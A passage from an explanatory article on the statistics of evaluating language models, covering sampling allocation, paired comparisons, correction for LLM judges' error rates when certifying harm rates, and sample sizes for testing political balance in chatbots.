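where N_h is the size of the stratum and S_h is the standard deviation of the scores within it. GUS's *Neyman allocation*, a definition from Poland's statistical office, notes that this gives the smallest sampling error for a fixed sample size. If strata differ in cost per observation, the tester also divides each stratum's share by the square root of that cost.

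When each prompt gets one generation, scored yes or no, S is √(p(1 − p)), which is about 0.10 for the ordinary requests and 0.49 for the borderline ones. With 2,000 prompts, the plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Ordinary | Borderline | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 1,800 | about 200 | 0.48 points |
| Proportional allocation | 1,800 | 200 | 0.41 points |
| Neyman allocation | 1,293 | 707 | 0.31 points |

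With Neyman allocation, about 824 prompts would give the same precision as a simple random sample of 2,000. The tester has to weight each stratum's results by its true share of the population, because the unweighted refusal rate in the Neyman sample would be about 15%, three times the real rate.

The standard deviations are unknown before the test, and a bad guess can distort the allocation. If a small pilot finds no refusals among the ordinary requests, the estimated standard deviation for that stratum is zero and the formula gives it no observations. A compromise between proportional and Neyman allocation protects against this. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, published by Statistics Canada, proves that the optimum among such compromises lies in a flat region, so the exact mix matters little.

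Testers can also update the allocation as results come in. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) send more repeat queries to the responses whose judge scores vary most. They aim to reduce the error on the worst-estimated response, whereas Neyman allocation minimises the error of the overall average. Neither method is designed for comparing groups, which requires enough observations in every group.

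### Comparing on the same prompts

When a developer compares two versions of a model, sending both the same prompts saves samples. Some prompts draw refusals from almost any model and others from almost none. If each version gets its own prompts, one may happen to get more of the difficult ones. With shared prompts, that difference cancels. The variance of the difference between the two averages is

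( V₁ + V₂ − 2C ) / n

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two versions' scores on a prompt and C is the covariance of their elicitation probabilities. Pairing removes only between-prompt variance, because the luck in one version's response has nothing to do with the luck in the other's.

The equivalence test with a 5-point margin, 80% power and no true difference needs 1,713 independent observations per version for rates near 50%. Suppose both versions have the even spread of elicitation probabilities in Miller's example, and the two versions' probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across prompts. With one generation from each version per prompt, the variance of the difference on one prompt falls from 0.5 to 0.35, so 1,199 shared prompts are enough. With ten generations from each version, the variance is 0.05 and 172 prompts are enough.

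Repeats help so much here because pairing has already removed most of the between-prompt variance. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and settings and found that, in paired comparisons, the noise from generating responses usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if the analysis ignores the pairing and uses one generation per problem. Either pairing or averaging over many generations lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

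The best K therefore depends on whether the tester is estimating one model's rate or comparing two models. In one of Wang's examples, two training runs started from the same model, and the standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of that from generation, so the ratio of the variances, W/B, is about 36. If a prompt costs $2 and one generation from each model costs 2 cents in total, the best K is √(100 × 36) = 60, compared with 20 for the single model above.

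Wang's rule of thumb for planning before any data exist is that, with one generation per question, the variance of a paired difference is roughly p(1 − p), about half what independent samples would give. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so it is unclear whether refusals or political lean follow the same pattern.

### Why lowering the temperature does not help

Sampling at temperature 0 removes nearly all the within-prompt variance, but it can increase the between-prompt variance. Miller shows this using questions that the model answers with a single token, true or false. At temperature 0, the model always gives the more probable answer, so every elicitation probability above 0.5 becomes 1 and every one below 0.5 becomes 0. If the probabilities were originally spread evenly between 0 and 1, the within-prompt variance falls from 1/6 to 0, but the between-prompt variance rises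 from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for one generation per prompt is unchanged, and more generations per prompt can no longer reduce it.

Wang observed a similar tradeoff on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from generation at temperature 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

A lower temperature can also change the rate being measured. In another of Miller's examples, the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. Their average is 2/3, but at temperature 0 the measured rate is 3/4. If every prompt had a 1% chance of a harmful one-token answer, the measured rate at temperature 0 would be zero. A test should use the temperature the model will have in deployment.

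When answers are a single token, a better way to remove the randomness of sampling is to read the probability that the model assigns to each answer and average those probabilities. This has the same effect as unlimited generations per prompt, and in Miller's first example it reduces the variance by two thirds compared with scoring one generation.

### Running a pilot

These calculations need values for B and W, which a tester can estimate from a pilot with at least two generations per prompt. The pilot should draw prompts the same way as the main test and use the same model settings. If the prompts come in groups, such as paraphrases of one request, Miller advises drawing whole groups.

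For each prompt, the tester calculates a, the share of its K generations that show the behaviour. The estimates are then

W = average over prompts of a(1 − a) × K/(K − 1)

B = variance of a across prompts − W/K

The second line includes a subtraction because the shares would vary by chance even if every prompt had the same elicitation probability. Suppose a pilot of 100 prompts with five generations each gives W = 0.167 and a variance of 0.117 across prompts. Then B = 0.117 − 0.033, or about 0.083, and ρ is about 1/3. Without the subtraction, ρ would be 0.41.

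Mustahsan and colleagues don't correct for luck inflating the between-question variance. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, their estimated correlation falls from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64, roughly as such inflation would predict. Their advice to use 8 to 32 or more runs is therefore probably too cautious for a tester who applies the correction. Adding prompts does not remove this bias. In a paired comparison on 500 maths problems with five generations each, Wang found that the uncorrected estimate of the between-question variance was off by about 70%, even after resampling the problems to a set of 2,000.

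Mixing different kinds of task in a pilot also inflates the correlation. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which compares configurations of AI agents, estimates the correlation separately for each task. Otherwise, differences between the tasks' average scores would count as differences between configurations. A tester who plans to stratify should likewise estimate B and W within each stratum.

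An earlier test can sometimes replace the pilot. Aliaga and Ren recover the correlation from a published design effect by subtracting 1 and dividing by m − 1. Miller's ratio of 1.88 for MGSM, squared, gives a design effect of 3.53. MGSM has ten translations per problem, so the correlation is 2.53/9, or 0.28.

If a pilot of 100 prompts with five generations each gives an estimated ρ of 1/3, the 95% interval is about 0.24 to 0.43, by a standard approximation for normally distributed scores. This uncertainty hardly affects the choice of K, which would be between 16 and 25 at a cost ratio of 200, but it has more effect on the number of prompts. For a margin of error of 3 points with 20 generations per prompt, the tester needs 392 prompts if ρ is 1/3 and 490 if it is 0.43, so it is safer to plan for 490. The tester could also re-estimate ρ during the main test and adjust the sample size. *Methods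 for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* describes this practice in medicine, but cautions that nobody knows how early such an estimate is stable enough to use.

For a rare harm, the pilot will probably contain no harmful responses, in which case both estimated variances will be zero. Repeatedly sampling one prompt can help find rare outputs, but the safest way to put a simple limit on the harm rate is to draw many prompts independently and generate one response to each. The design effect is then 1, whatever the within-prompt correlation.

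## Accounting for errors that a larger sample leaves in place

Scoring 10,000 responses with one judge and one set of instructions gives a precise estimate of how often that judge, given those instructions, flags the model. A stricter judge or slightly different instructions would give a different rate. Adding prompts does not bring the two rates together, and the usual standard error does not include the difference.

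Suppose that reasonable choices of judge and wording shift the measured rate up or down with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that the rate is near 50%. The tester picks one combination of judge and wording and calculates the usual 95% interval from independent responses. With 100 responses, the interval contains the average over all combinations 94% of the time, because ordinary sampling error is much larger than the shift. This falls to 84% with 1,000 responses and 46% with 10,000, because the interval narrows around the rate for the chosen combination rather than the average.

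*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, by Solomon Messing, shows the same pattern in 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. Three judges scored the matches under five wordings, and Messing treated the average of all these scores as the true value. Intervals based on one judge and one wording contained that value reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

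### Total evaluation error

Messing's framework, called total evaluation error, gives each source of variation its own term. Take n items (each a prompt with its response), v wordings of the instructions, m judges and K repeated calls. At a fixed temperature, the variance of the average score is roughly

variance = σ²(item)/n + σ²(wording)/v + σ²(judge)/m + σ²(item × wording)/(nv) + σ²(item × judge)/(nm) + σ²(wording × judge)/(vm) + σ²(rest)/(nvm) + σ²(repeat)/(nvmK)

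The published formula has two further temperature terms, which shrink in the same way as the item and wording terms. A term such as "item × judge" measures how much judges disagree about particular items, beyond differences in their general strictness. The formula extends the one for prompts and generations, and it shows that adding items shrinks only the terms with n in the denominator.

To estimate the terms, the tester runs a small pilot in which every judge scores every item under every wording, then fits a statistical model that divides the variance among the terms. The tester can then put larger values of n, v or m into the formula to project the standard error of a bigger test before running it. In Messing's simulations under the default assumptions, the projection identified the most useful change every time.

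The wordings in the pilot have to ask for the same thing. On MMLU, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses to it were cut off. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the wordings' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%, so Messing excluded that wording.

### Three judges and 141 safety items

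Messing applied the framework to 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Four models answered each prompt, and dropping three refusals left 141 items. Three judges then decided whether each response was safe. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", and the judges disagreed mostly about the remaining borderline cases.

Differences between the judges' average verdicts made up 43.8% of the variance of the overall score. Judges' disagreements over particular items made up 16.7%, and their differing reactions to the wordings 12.4%. Adding items would not have reduced the first and last of these components, which together made up 56% of the variance, so even an unlimited number of items would have lowered the standard error by only about a quarter.

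The usual design would use 141 items, one wording and one judge. Using three wordings and three judges lowers the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Five wordings, three judges and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the usual design and reduce the error by only another 5%. Using fewer items and more judges lowers the error by 9% at the original cost.

Rotating the judges is another remedy that takes little extra computation. *CyclicJudge* assigns them to responses in turn, so that each scores an equal share and their average differences in strictness cancel. In its tests on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, five judges ranked three different models first. With five judge calls per question, the winner differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of repeated samples when a single judge did all the scoring, and in 20% when the judges rotated. Rotation cannot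 remove a bias that all the judges share.

The choice of judge and wording also lets a developer select a favorable result. Messing estimates how much a developer could gain on Chatbot Arena by submitting 27 variants of a model and publishing only the best score. With one judge and one wording, the expected gain is 41 points on the site's rating scale. Averaging over three judges and five wordings reduces it to 7 points. A certificate should therefore use judges and wordings fixed before anyone sees the scores.

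Other settings can matter as much as the judge. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests models on command-line tasks through a harness, the software that passes a model's commands to a computer. Its published intervals account only for variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, and they overlap for 12 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Messing's intervals also include variation between tasks and harnesses, and they overlap for all 16.

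### A judge that suits one model better than another

When one judge scores two models, its general strictness cancels out of the difference between them. A liking for one model's style does not. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected about 350,000 judgments to measure this. For each system, meaning a model with a particular prompt configuration, the error variance that matters in a comparison is

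σ²(system × item)/n + σ²(system × judge)/m + σ²(system × item × judge)/(nm) + σ²(repeat)/(nmK)

The system-by-judge term doesn't depend on the number of items, n, so only more judges can reduce it. With one judge and a generic scale from 0 to 5, the smallest detectable difference on MT-Bench was 0.63 points with 30 items and 0.54 with all 80. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench that Anand found in published papers were smaller than that. These figures come from a panel of nine judges that included an outdated one and a deliberately weak one, so a panel of current models could probably detect smaller differences.

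Anand also calculates reliability, the share of the variance in systems' average scores that reflects real differences between the systems. With MT-Bench's own instructions and scale, two judges scoring 30 items reached a reliability of 0.75. A single judge needed 77 items to match that, and would not reach 0.80 with any number of items.

Asking judges to pick the better of two answers instead of giving a score nearly removed this limit. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so testers who compare answers this way need to run both orders. They should also use judges from different developers, because in Anand's test of five open-weight judges, those from different model families disagreed about twice as much as those from the same family.

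Judge error is a bigger problem in certification than in a comparison between models, because a certificate compares one model's rate with a fixed tolerance, so the judge's general strictness no longer cancels out. Adding judges makes the result more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. When Anand increased the number of judges from one to nine and the number of items from 10 to 50, on a set of summaries that experts had rated, reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. Measuring how often judges are wrong requires human labels.

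### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge catches 70% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If a model's true harm rate is 12%, the judge flags about 9.3% of its responses. A tester who treated the flagged rate as the true harm rate would probably certify the model as meeting a 10% tolerance that it actually exceeds.

The test that Feng and colleagues propose corrects for this. People first label a calibration set, a random sample of the model's responses, and the judge scores the same responses. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of the harmful ones that the judge flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of the harmless ones that it flags. The tester then works out how often the judge would flag a model exactly at the tolerance τ:

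τ′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × τ

Feng and colleagues write the tolerance as α and this shifted threshold as α′. For the judge above, τ′ is 7.9%, so the model with 9.3% flagged no longer looks acceptable.

Next, the judge scores a much larger set of responses. The model passes, with a 5% chance of a wrong certificate, if the flagged share is below

τ′ − 1.645 × √( τ′(1 − τ′)/n_J + τ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − τ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ )

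where n_J is the number of responses that only the judge scored, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless responses in the calibration set. The last two terms under the root are the variance correction. They allow for error in the estimated TPR and FPR, and scoring more responses with the judge does not shrink them.

Suppose the tolerance is 10%, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% on a calibration set of 50 harmful and 950 harmless responses. The shifted threshold is then 9.9%. With 10,000 judged responses, the model passes if the judge flags fewer than 8.92% of them. Unlimited judged responses would raise that limit only to 9.05%. With 10,000 responses but no variance correction, the limit would be 9.41%, and the test would certify bad models too often.

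Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong certificate is at most 5% plus a remainder that shrinks with the square roots of n_J, n₁ and n₀. They describe this control as holding in finite samples, but the remainder could be large if the calibration set contains few harmful responses. They also advise choosing the judge on separate data, because picking the one that looks best on the calibration set makes wrong certificates more likely.

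### When the judge is worth using

The tester could ignore the judge and test the model on the human labels alone. With large samples, Feng and colleagues' test has more power than that if

(TPR − FPR)² > [ τ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/R + (1 − τ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − R) ] / [ R(1 − R) ]

where R is the model's true failure rate. In the example, if R is 5%, the left side is 0.79 and the right side is 0.56. With unlimited judged responses, the 1,000 human labels then do the work of about 1,420. If the judge's FPR were 5% instead of 1%, they would do the work of only about 590, and the tester would be better off without the judge. The two methods break even at an FPR of about 2.2%.

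Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same data differently. It starts from the share of the large set that the judge flags, then subtracts the judge's average error on the calibration set:

estimated rate = flagged share of the large set − (flagged share of the calibration set − harmful share of the calibration set)

If the judge's flag rate in the calibration set is 2 percentage points too high, the tester subtracts 2 points from the estimate, without estimating TPR and FPR separately. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are poor predictors of the human labels.

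Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for both versions. For the judge with a 1% FPR, 1,000 human labels, 10,000 judged responses and a true harm rate of 5%, the standard errors are:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.69 points |
| Feng and colleagues' test, converted to the same scale | 0.63 points |
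| PPI | 0.44 points |
| PPI++ | 0.40 points |

Chen and colleagues also prove that PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than estimating the rate by inverting the TPR and FPR formula, unless the judge is perfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the inversion and gives a way to allocate the calibration labels that shortens the interval. On human preference data from Chatbot Arena, with a tenth of the labels available, 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide by inversion and 27 to 30 points wide by PPI++. The judges there were poor, which widens the inversion intervals most because inversion divides by TPR − FPR, which is small for a poor judge.

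PPI also beat Feng and colleagues' test in most of their experiments. They accept the loss of power because their method shows how the judge goes wrong, which helps in choosing a better judge. PPI++ is probably the better default for a certificate at a moderate tolerance. The judge's TPR and FPR are still worth reporting with it.

When human labels are few, a tester can also restrict the judge's TPR and FPR to plausible ranges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduces the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when responses are also split by the judge's confidence and treated separately. The method accepts some bias to lower the variance. That is reasonable for an estimate but risky for a certificate, since the bias could make a bad model look safe.

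### A 1% false-positive rate and a 0.1% tolerance

Now lower the tolerance to 0.1% and keep the judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. If the model never gives a harmful answer, the judge flags 1.00% of its responses. If the model is exactly at the tolerance, the judge flags

0.01 + (0.90 − 0.01) × 0.001 = 1.089%

The verdict depends on a difference of 0.089 points, so the tester has to know the FPR more precisely than that. Suppose the TPR is known exactly, the judge scores unlimited responses, and the model never fails. For a 5% chance of a wrong certificate and 80% power, the number of harmless responses that people must label is

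n₀ = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (1 − τ)² × FPR(1 − FPR) / [ (TPR − FPR) × τ ]² ≈ 77,000

Without a judge, about 3,000 human-checked responses, none of them harmful, would certify the same model. Using the judge requires about 26 times as many human labels.

Plain PPI does not solve the problem, because it would need about 61,000 labels here. PPI++ fails more dangerously. If the calibration set contains no harmful responses, it gives the judge no weight and estimates both the harm rate and its standard error as zero. A tester who applied the formulas mechanically would then certify the model on ten responses labeled harmless.

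Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a general limit on what a judge can save. If a test would need n* human labels without a judge, then with one it still needs at least

n* × (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ones. When r² is 0.7 and n* is 200, for instance, 2,000 judged responses reduce the human labels to 65, but no number could reduce them below 60. For the judge in the example, r² is 0.73 when 5% of responses are harmful and only 0.07 when 0.1% are. The same judge can save up to 73% of the human labels at the higher rate and 7% at the lower one, because nearly everything it flags at the lower rate is a false alarm.

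The FPR also has to be the same in the calibration set as in the responses under test. If it were 1.1% in one and 1.0% in the other, the error would exceed the 0.089-point difference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a judge's calibration for another model relies on the judge's error rates staying the same, which is hardly a safe assumption at a tolerance of 0.1%. Even at ordinary rates, a poorly estimated FPR can produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the estimate for one film catalogue rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out negative.

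### Checking the flagged responses by hand

Having people review every response that the judge flags takes much less work. They can discard the false alarms, so the tester no longer has to estimate the FPR. The tester still doesn't know how many harmful responses the judge missed.

If the judge catches a share TPR of the harmful responses, a model at the 0.1% tolerance produces confirmed harmful responses at a rate of TPR × 0.1%. The tester needs enough judged responses to make it unlikely that such a model would produce none. For a 5% chance of a wrong certificate and an FPR of 1%, the numbers are:

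| Judge's true-positive rate | Responses to judge | Flagged responses to review, if all are harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,995 | about 30 |
| 90% | 3,328 | about 33 |
| 50% | 5,990 | about 60 |
| 10% | 29,956 | about 300 |

If the judge has a true positive rate of 90%, about 33 human reviews replace 77,000 labels. A judge that misses half of the harmful responses has to score twice as many responses, but judge calls are cheap. A tester can therefore use a lenient judge, as long as they know how lenient it is.

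Measuring the judge's TPR takes harmful responses, which a good model rarely produces. The tester can collect them from other models or from deliberate attacks. If the judge flags 180 of 200 known harmful responses, its TPR is at least about 85%, at 97.5% confidence. If the tester allows another 2.5% risk of error from chance in the main test, that test needs about 4,340 judged responses. People would review about 43 of these, bringing the total to roughly 243 human labels. But this assumes that the judge flags the tested model's failures as often as the collected ones. If the tested model's failures are subtler, the true TPR is lower and the certificate is too generous.

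Reviewing a random sample of unflagged responses tests that assumption, but only weakly if the sample is small. If people review 300 unflagged responses and find none harmful, up to 1% of the unflagged responses could still be harmful, which is ten times the tolerance. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 reviews, as many as testing without a judge. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of judges that check answers against source documents, reviewers found that none of 25 apparent false alarms were genuine, but the rate of genuine ones could still be as high as about 12%. The corresponding limit for missed errors was about 10%.

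Missed failures also make the estimate erratic. Suppose a judge with a TPR of 90% scores 100,000 responses from a model with a harm rate of 0.05%, half the tolerance. It flags 45 of the 50 harmful responses, along with about 1,000 harmless ones. People review every flagged response and 2,000 of the roughly 99,000 unflagged ones. Kim's design allows such unequal sampling with the usual stratum weights, so each reviewed unflagged response represents about 49 unflagged responses.

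There is a 90% chance that the sample contains none of the five missed responses, in which case the estimate is 0.045%. If it contains one, the estimate rises to about 0.094%. Even if it contains none, the upper limit for the unflagged responses alone is about 0.15%, so the model fails after more than 3,000 reviews. If the tester can instead rely on a TPR of at least 85%, the 45 confirmed cases put the upper limit at about 0.07%, and the model passes.

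The reviewers should not see the judge's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed them on its labelling form and acknowledges that this pulls human labels towards the judge's. In a safety test, a reviewer influenced this way would tend to miss the harmful responses that the judge had missed, so the tester would overestimate the judge's TPR.

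## Testing whether a model is balanced between values or political positions

People who call a chatbot politically balanced may mean one of three things. They may mean that it treats opposing requests equally, so that a request to argue for a tax cut gets as good an answer as a request to argue against it. To test this, an evaluator samples mirrored pairs of requests and compares the two answers in each pair. They may instead mean that the model's positions average out near a chosen midpoint on a left-right scale. Testing that takes a sample of questions and a score for each answer. Or they may mean that its answers are spread like those of a reference population, so that if 30% of voters put security first, about 30% of the answers do too. This third claim covers a whole distribution, so testing it usually takes the largest sample.

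A model can meet one of these definitions and fail another. If it always takes the centrist position, its average is at the midpoint, but its answers vary far less than any electorate's. A model that argues equally well for both sides on request may still lean left when a user asks for its opinion.

### Mirrored requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 mirrored pairs. They cover 150 topics, mostly from US politics, and nine types of task, such as writing a persuasive essay or a funny story. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, which documents the code, explains the scoring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether one answer is better or the two are similarly helpful. A pair counts as even-handed if the judge gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5, and a model's score is its share of even-handed pairs.

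Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. If the 1,350 pairs were independent, a score of 94% would have a margin of error of 1.3 points. But each topic has nine pairs, and if pairs on the same topic had a correlation of 0.1, the margin would be 1.7 points. Anthropic warns that results from a rerun may fall outside its reported confidence intervals, because each run generates new responses.

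Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the same test. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% and the earlier Mythos 5 scored 94.9%. The text gives no interval, but if the pairs are independent, the 3.4-point difference has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

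These scores do not show which side a model favours. At 94%, about 81 of the 1,350 pairs are uneven. The model may have given the better answer to the left-wing request in all 81, or in only half of them. A tester can measure the direction by scoring each pair +1 if the left-wing request got the better answer, −1 if the right-wing request did, and 0 if the answers were similar. If 6% of pairs are uneven and the true average is zero, the variance of these scores is 0.06. Certifying that the average is within 2 points of zero, with an equivalence test at 80% power, then takes

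n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.06 / 0.02² ≈ 1,285

independent pairs, so a test of this size is about large enough. For a model with 34% uneven pairs, like Llama 4, it would take about 7,280.

Judge models can also apply different standards of equal treatment. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude with GPT-5 as the judge on 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer was neutral in tone but did not do what the user had asked, while Claude rated such pairs as uneven. The two judges' scores differed most for Llama 4.

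OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that also varies the slant of the request, but scores each answer separately. It has about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics: a neutral question, two that lean left and two that lean right, with one of each pair worded mildly and the other in emotionally charged language. A judge scores each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), looking for five faults, such as dismissing the user's view or covering only one side. Among the older models, the worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. The text doesn't give confidence intervals or the standard deviation of the scores, so readers can't tell how precise these figures are. Zero is not a realistic target, since OpenAI's own reference answers did not achieve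 it.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but it does not give the sample's size. Even if none of the sampled responses were biased, certifying a rate below 0.01% would take about 30,000 independent responses. The percentage also depends heavily on counting all responses, since most requests have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of requests were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the responses to political requests.

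### A lean that twenty scenarios cannot rule out

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) measured the average political lean of eight models. It uses 20 role-play scenarios on subjects such as the minimum wage and police cameras. Each scenario has four stages, which push the model increasingly hard to take a position. Three judges score the responses on ten traits, such as egalitarianism and deference to authority, and a weighted sum of these scores runs from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

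Seven of the models leaned significantly to the left. The exception was Grok, which had a mean of −7.81 and a standard deviation of 30.83 across 20 scenarios. Its standard error is 30.83/√20, or 6.9 points, so the mean is 1.13 standard errors below zero, which gives the p-value of 0.27 that the paper reports. The 95% interval, from −22.2 to +6.6, includes zero, but it also includes a lean to the right about as large as the lean to the left that the paper found significant in Claude.

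Certifying that a model's mean is within 5 points of zero takes far more scenarios. The last column below gives the number needed for 80% power, assuming the model's true lean is exactly zero. This assumption is hypothetical for most of these models, since their intervals exclude zero.

| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | −7.81 | 30.83 | −22.2 to 6.6 | 326 |
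| DeepSeek | 37.32 | 25.38 | 25.4 to 49.2 | 221 |
| Llama | 38.64 | 19.84 | 29.4 to 47.9 | 135 |
| Claude | 24.79 | 12.98 | 18.7 to 30.9 | 58 |
| GPT | 29.11 | 8.13 | 25.3 to 32.9 | 23 |

If Grok's true lean were 2 points instead of zero, the test would need 653 different scenarios, and repeats of the original 20 would not count.

The tester also has to choose the averaging method in advance. Khetan and Khetan give two other overall scores for Grok, −22.7 and −17.84, and they give Llama's score as 38.64 in one table and 22.33 in another. The scores probably differ because they are averages over different stages of the role play, and the gaps are two to three times the 5-point margin.

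### Which midpoint

Zero on the PoliticsBench scale is the point where the weighted traits cancel out, which need not be political neutrality. Khetan and Khetan checked their judges on three specially written responses. The judges gave the left-leaning one an average of +50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one +15.5. Grok's verdict depends on which of these figures sets the midpoint:

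- If the midpoint is 0, Grok shows no significant lean.
- If it is +15.5, the score of the balanced response, Grok leans significantly to the right, because its whole interval lies below that score.
- If it is −6.1, halfway between the left-leaning and right-leaning responses, Grok's mean is less than 2 points from the centre, although 20 scenarios are still too few to certify it as balanced.

The +15.5 comes from a single response, so its exact value is not very reliable. Testing Grok on more scenarios would measure its mean more precisely, but it would not show which midpoint is right.

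Questionnaires have the same problem. Many researchers use the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and places the respondent on an economic and a social axis, each running from −10 to +10. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) see no reason to treat the center of these axes as the public's average opinion, which differs between societies. They also note that the statements have hardly changed since 2001, while the issues that divide people have changed.

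A score near the origin can also come from a model that ignores the questions. Debevc and colleagues calculate that answering at random gives an average of zero, with a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis. By the equivalence formula, 34 completed questionnaires would give an 80% chance of certifying that a model answering at random is within one point of the economic centre. A tester should check that the model responds to the content, for instance that it stops agreeing with a statement when the statement is reversed.

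Some people doubt that the centre is neutral. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* wonders whether a model in the exact middle would be neutral or biased towards centrism. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the researcher Hall warns that a neutral stance can reinforce the status quo, and sees "no clean solution". Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, calls for a clear and consistent definition, while Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition. This is a disagreement about values, so sampling cannot settle it. A developer can still make a testable claim by naming the reference point, as in "within 5 points of the average voter in this survey". Readers can then judge whether that reference point is the right one.

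### Balanced on average, slanted on each topic

A model that scores +20 on half of all topics and −20 on the other half has an average of zero, yet it is slanted on every topic. Grok's large standard deviation suggests that it is also slanted on many topics. If its scores followed a normal curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30.83, only about 13% of scenarios would score within 5 points of zero. Some of that spread comes from chance in the responses and the judging, but probably not most of it.

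Even models with a clear overall lean do not take that side on every issue. Khetan and Khetan list positions on five topics. Claude, which leans left on average, opposed a $25 minimum wage and a halfway house in the neighbourhood. All eight models supported letting people with extreme views give a talk, and none supported teaching gender theory in elementary schools.

A developer who claims balance on every topic needs a much larger sample. Suppose a judge marks each answer as leaning left or right, and the tolerance is 5 points either side of 50%. Certifying the average takes 857 independent answers, and so does certifying any one topic. But if ten topics each have an 80% chance of passing, all ten pass only 11% of the time. For a perfectly balanced model to have an 80% chance of passing on every topic, each topic needs more answers:

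| Claim | Answers per topic | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced on average | – | 857 |
| Balanced on each of 10 topics | 1,548 | 15,480 |
| Balanced on each of 150 topics | 2,326 | about 349,000 |

The tester does not need a stricter error rate for each topic. A model that is slanted on even one topic can get the certificate only by passing the test on that topic, which happens at most 5% of the time.

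Anthropic's test has only nine pairs per topic. Even if all nine were even-handed, the true rate on that topic could be as low as 72%, at 95% confidence. The test is more informative about types of task because it has 150 pairs for each. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 improved on its predecessor because it was more even-handed when asked to write humorous political stories or to persuade the user.

In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked four small open models how far they agreed with each of 239 policy statements on a seven-point scale, generating 30 answers to each. They counted a model as having a clear lean on a statement only if the whole 95% interval was more than 0.3 points from neutral. Gemma-3-4B had a clear lean on nearly every statement, and Gemma-3-12B on slightly more than half. This test does not certify that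 a model is neutral on the statements where it has no clear lean.

Thirty answers are plenty for measuring one statement in one wording. With the random variation that Huang and colleagues found, 16 would typically be enough to certify a truly neutral response as within 0.3 points of neutral. But rewording a statement without changing its meaning, for example by putting it in the passive, typically shifted the two Gemma models' answers by 0.5 to 1.2 points. These shifts are larger than the 0.3-point margin, so a claim about a topic also needs a sample of wordings.

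### Matching a whole distribution

Suppose a survey asks people which of ten values, such as security, fairness or tradition, matters most to them. A tester wants to know whether a chatbot's answers appeal to these values in the same proportions as people chose them in the survey. The tester has a judge record the main value in each answer.

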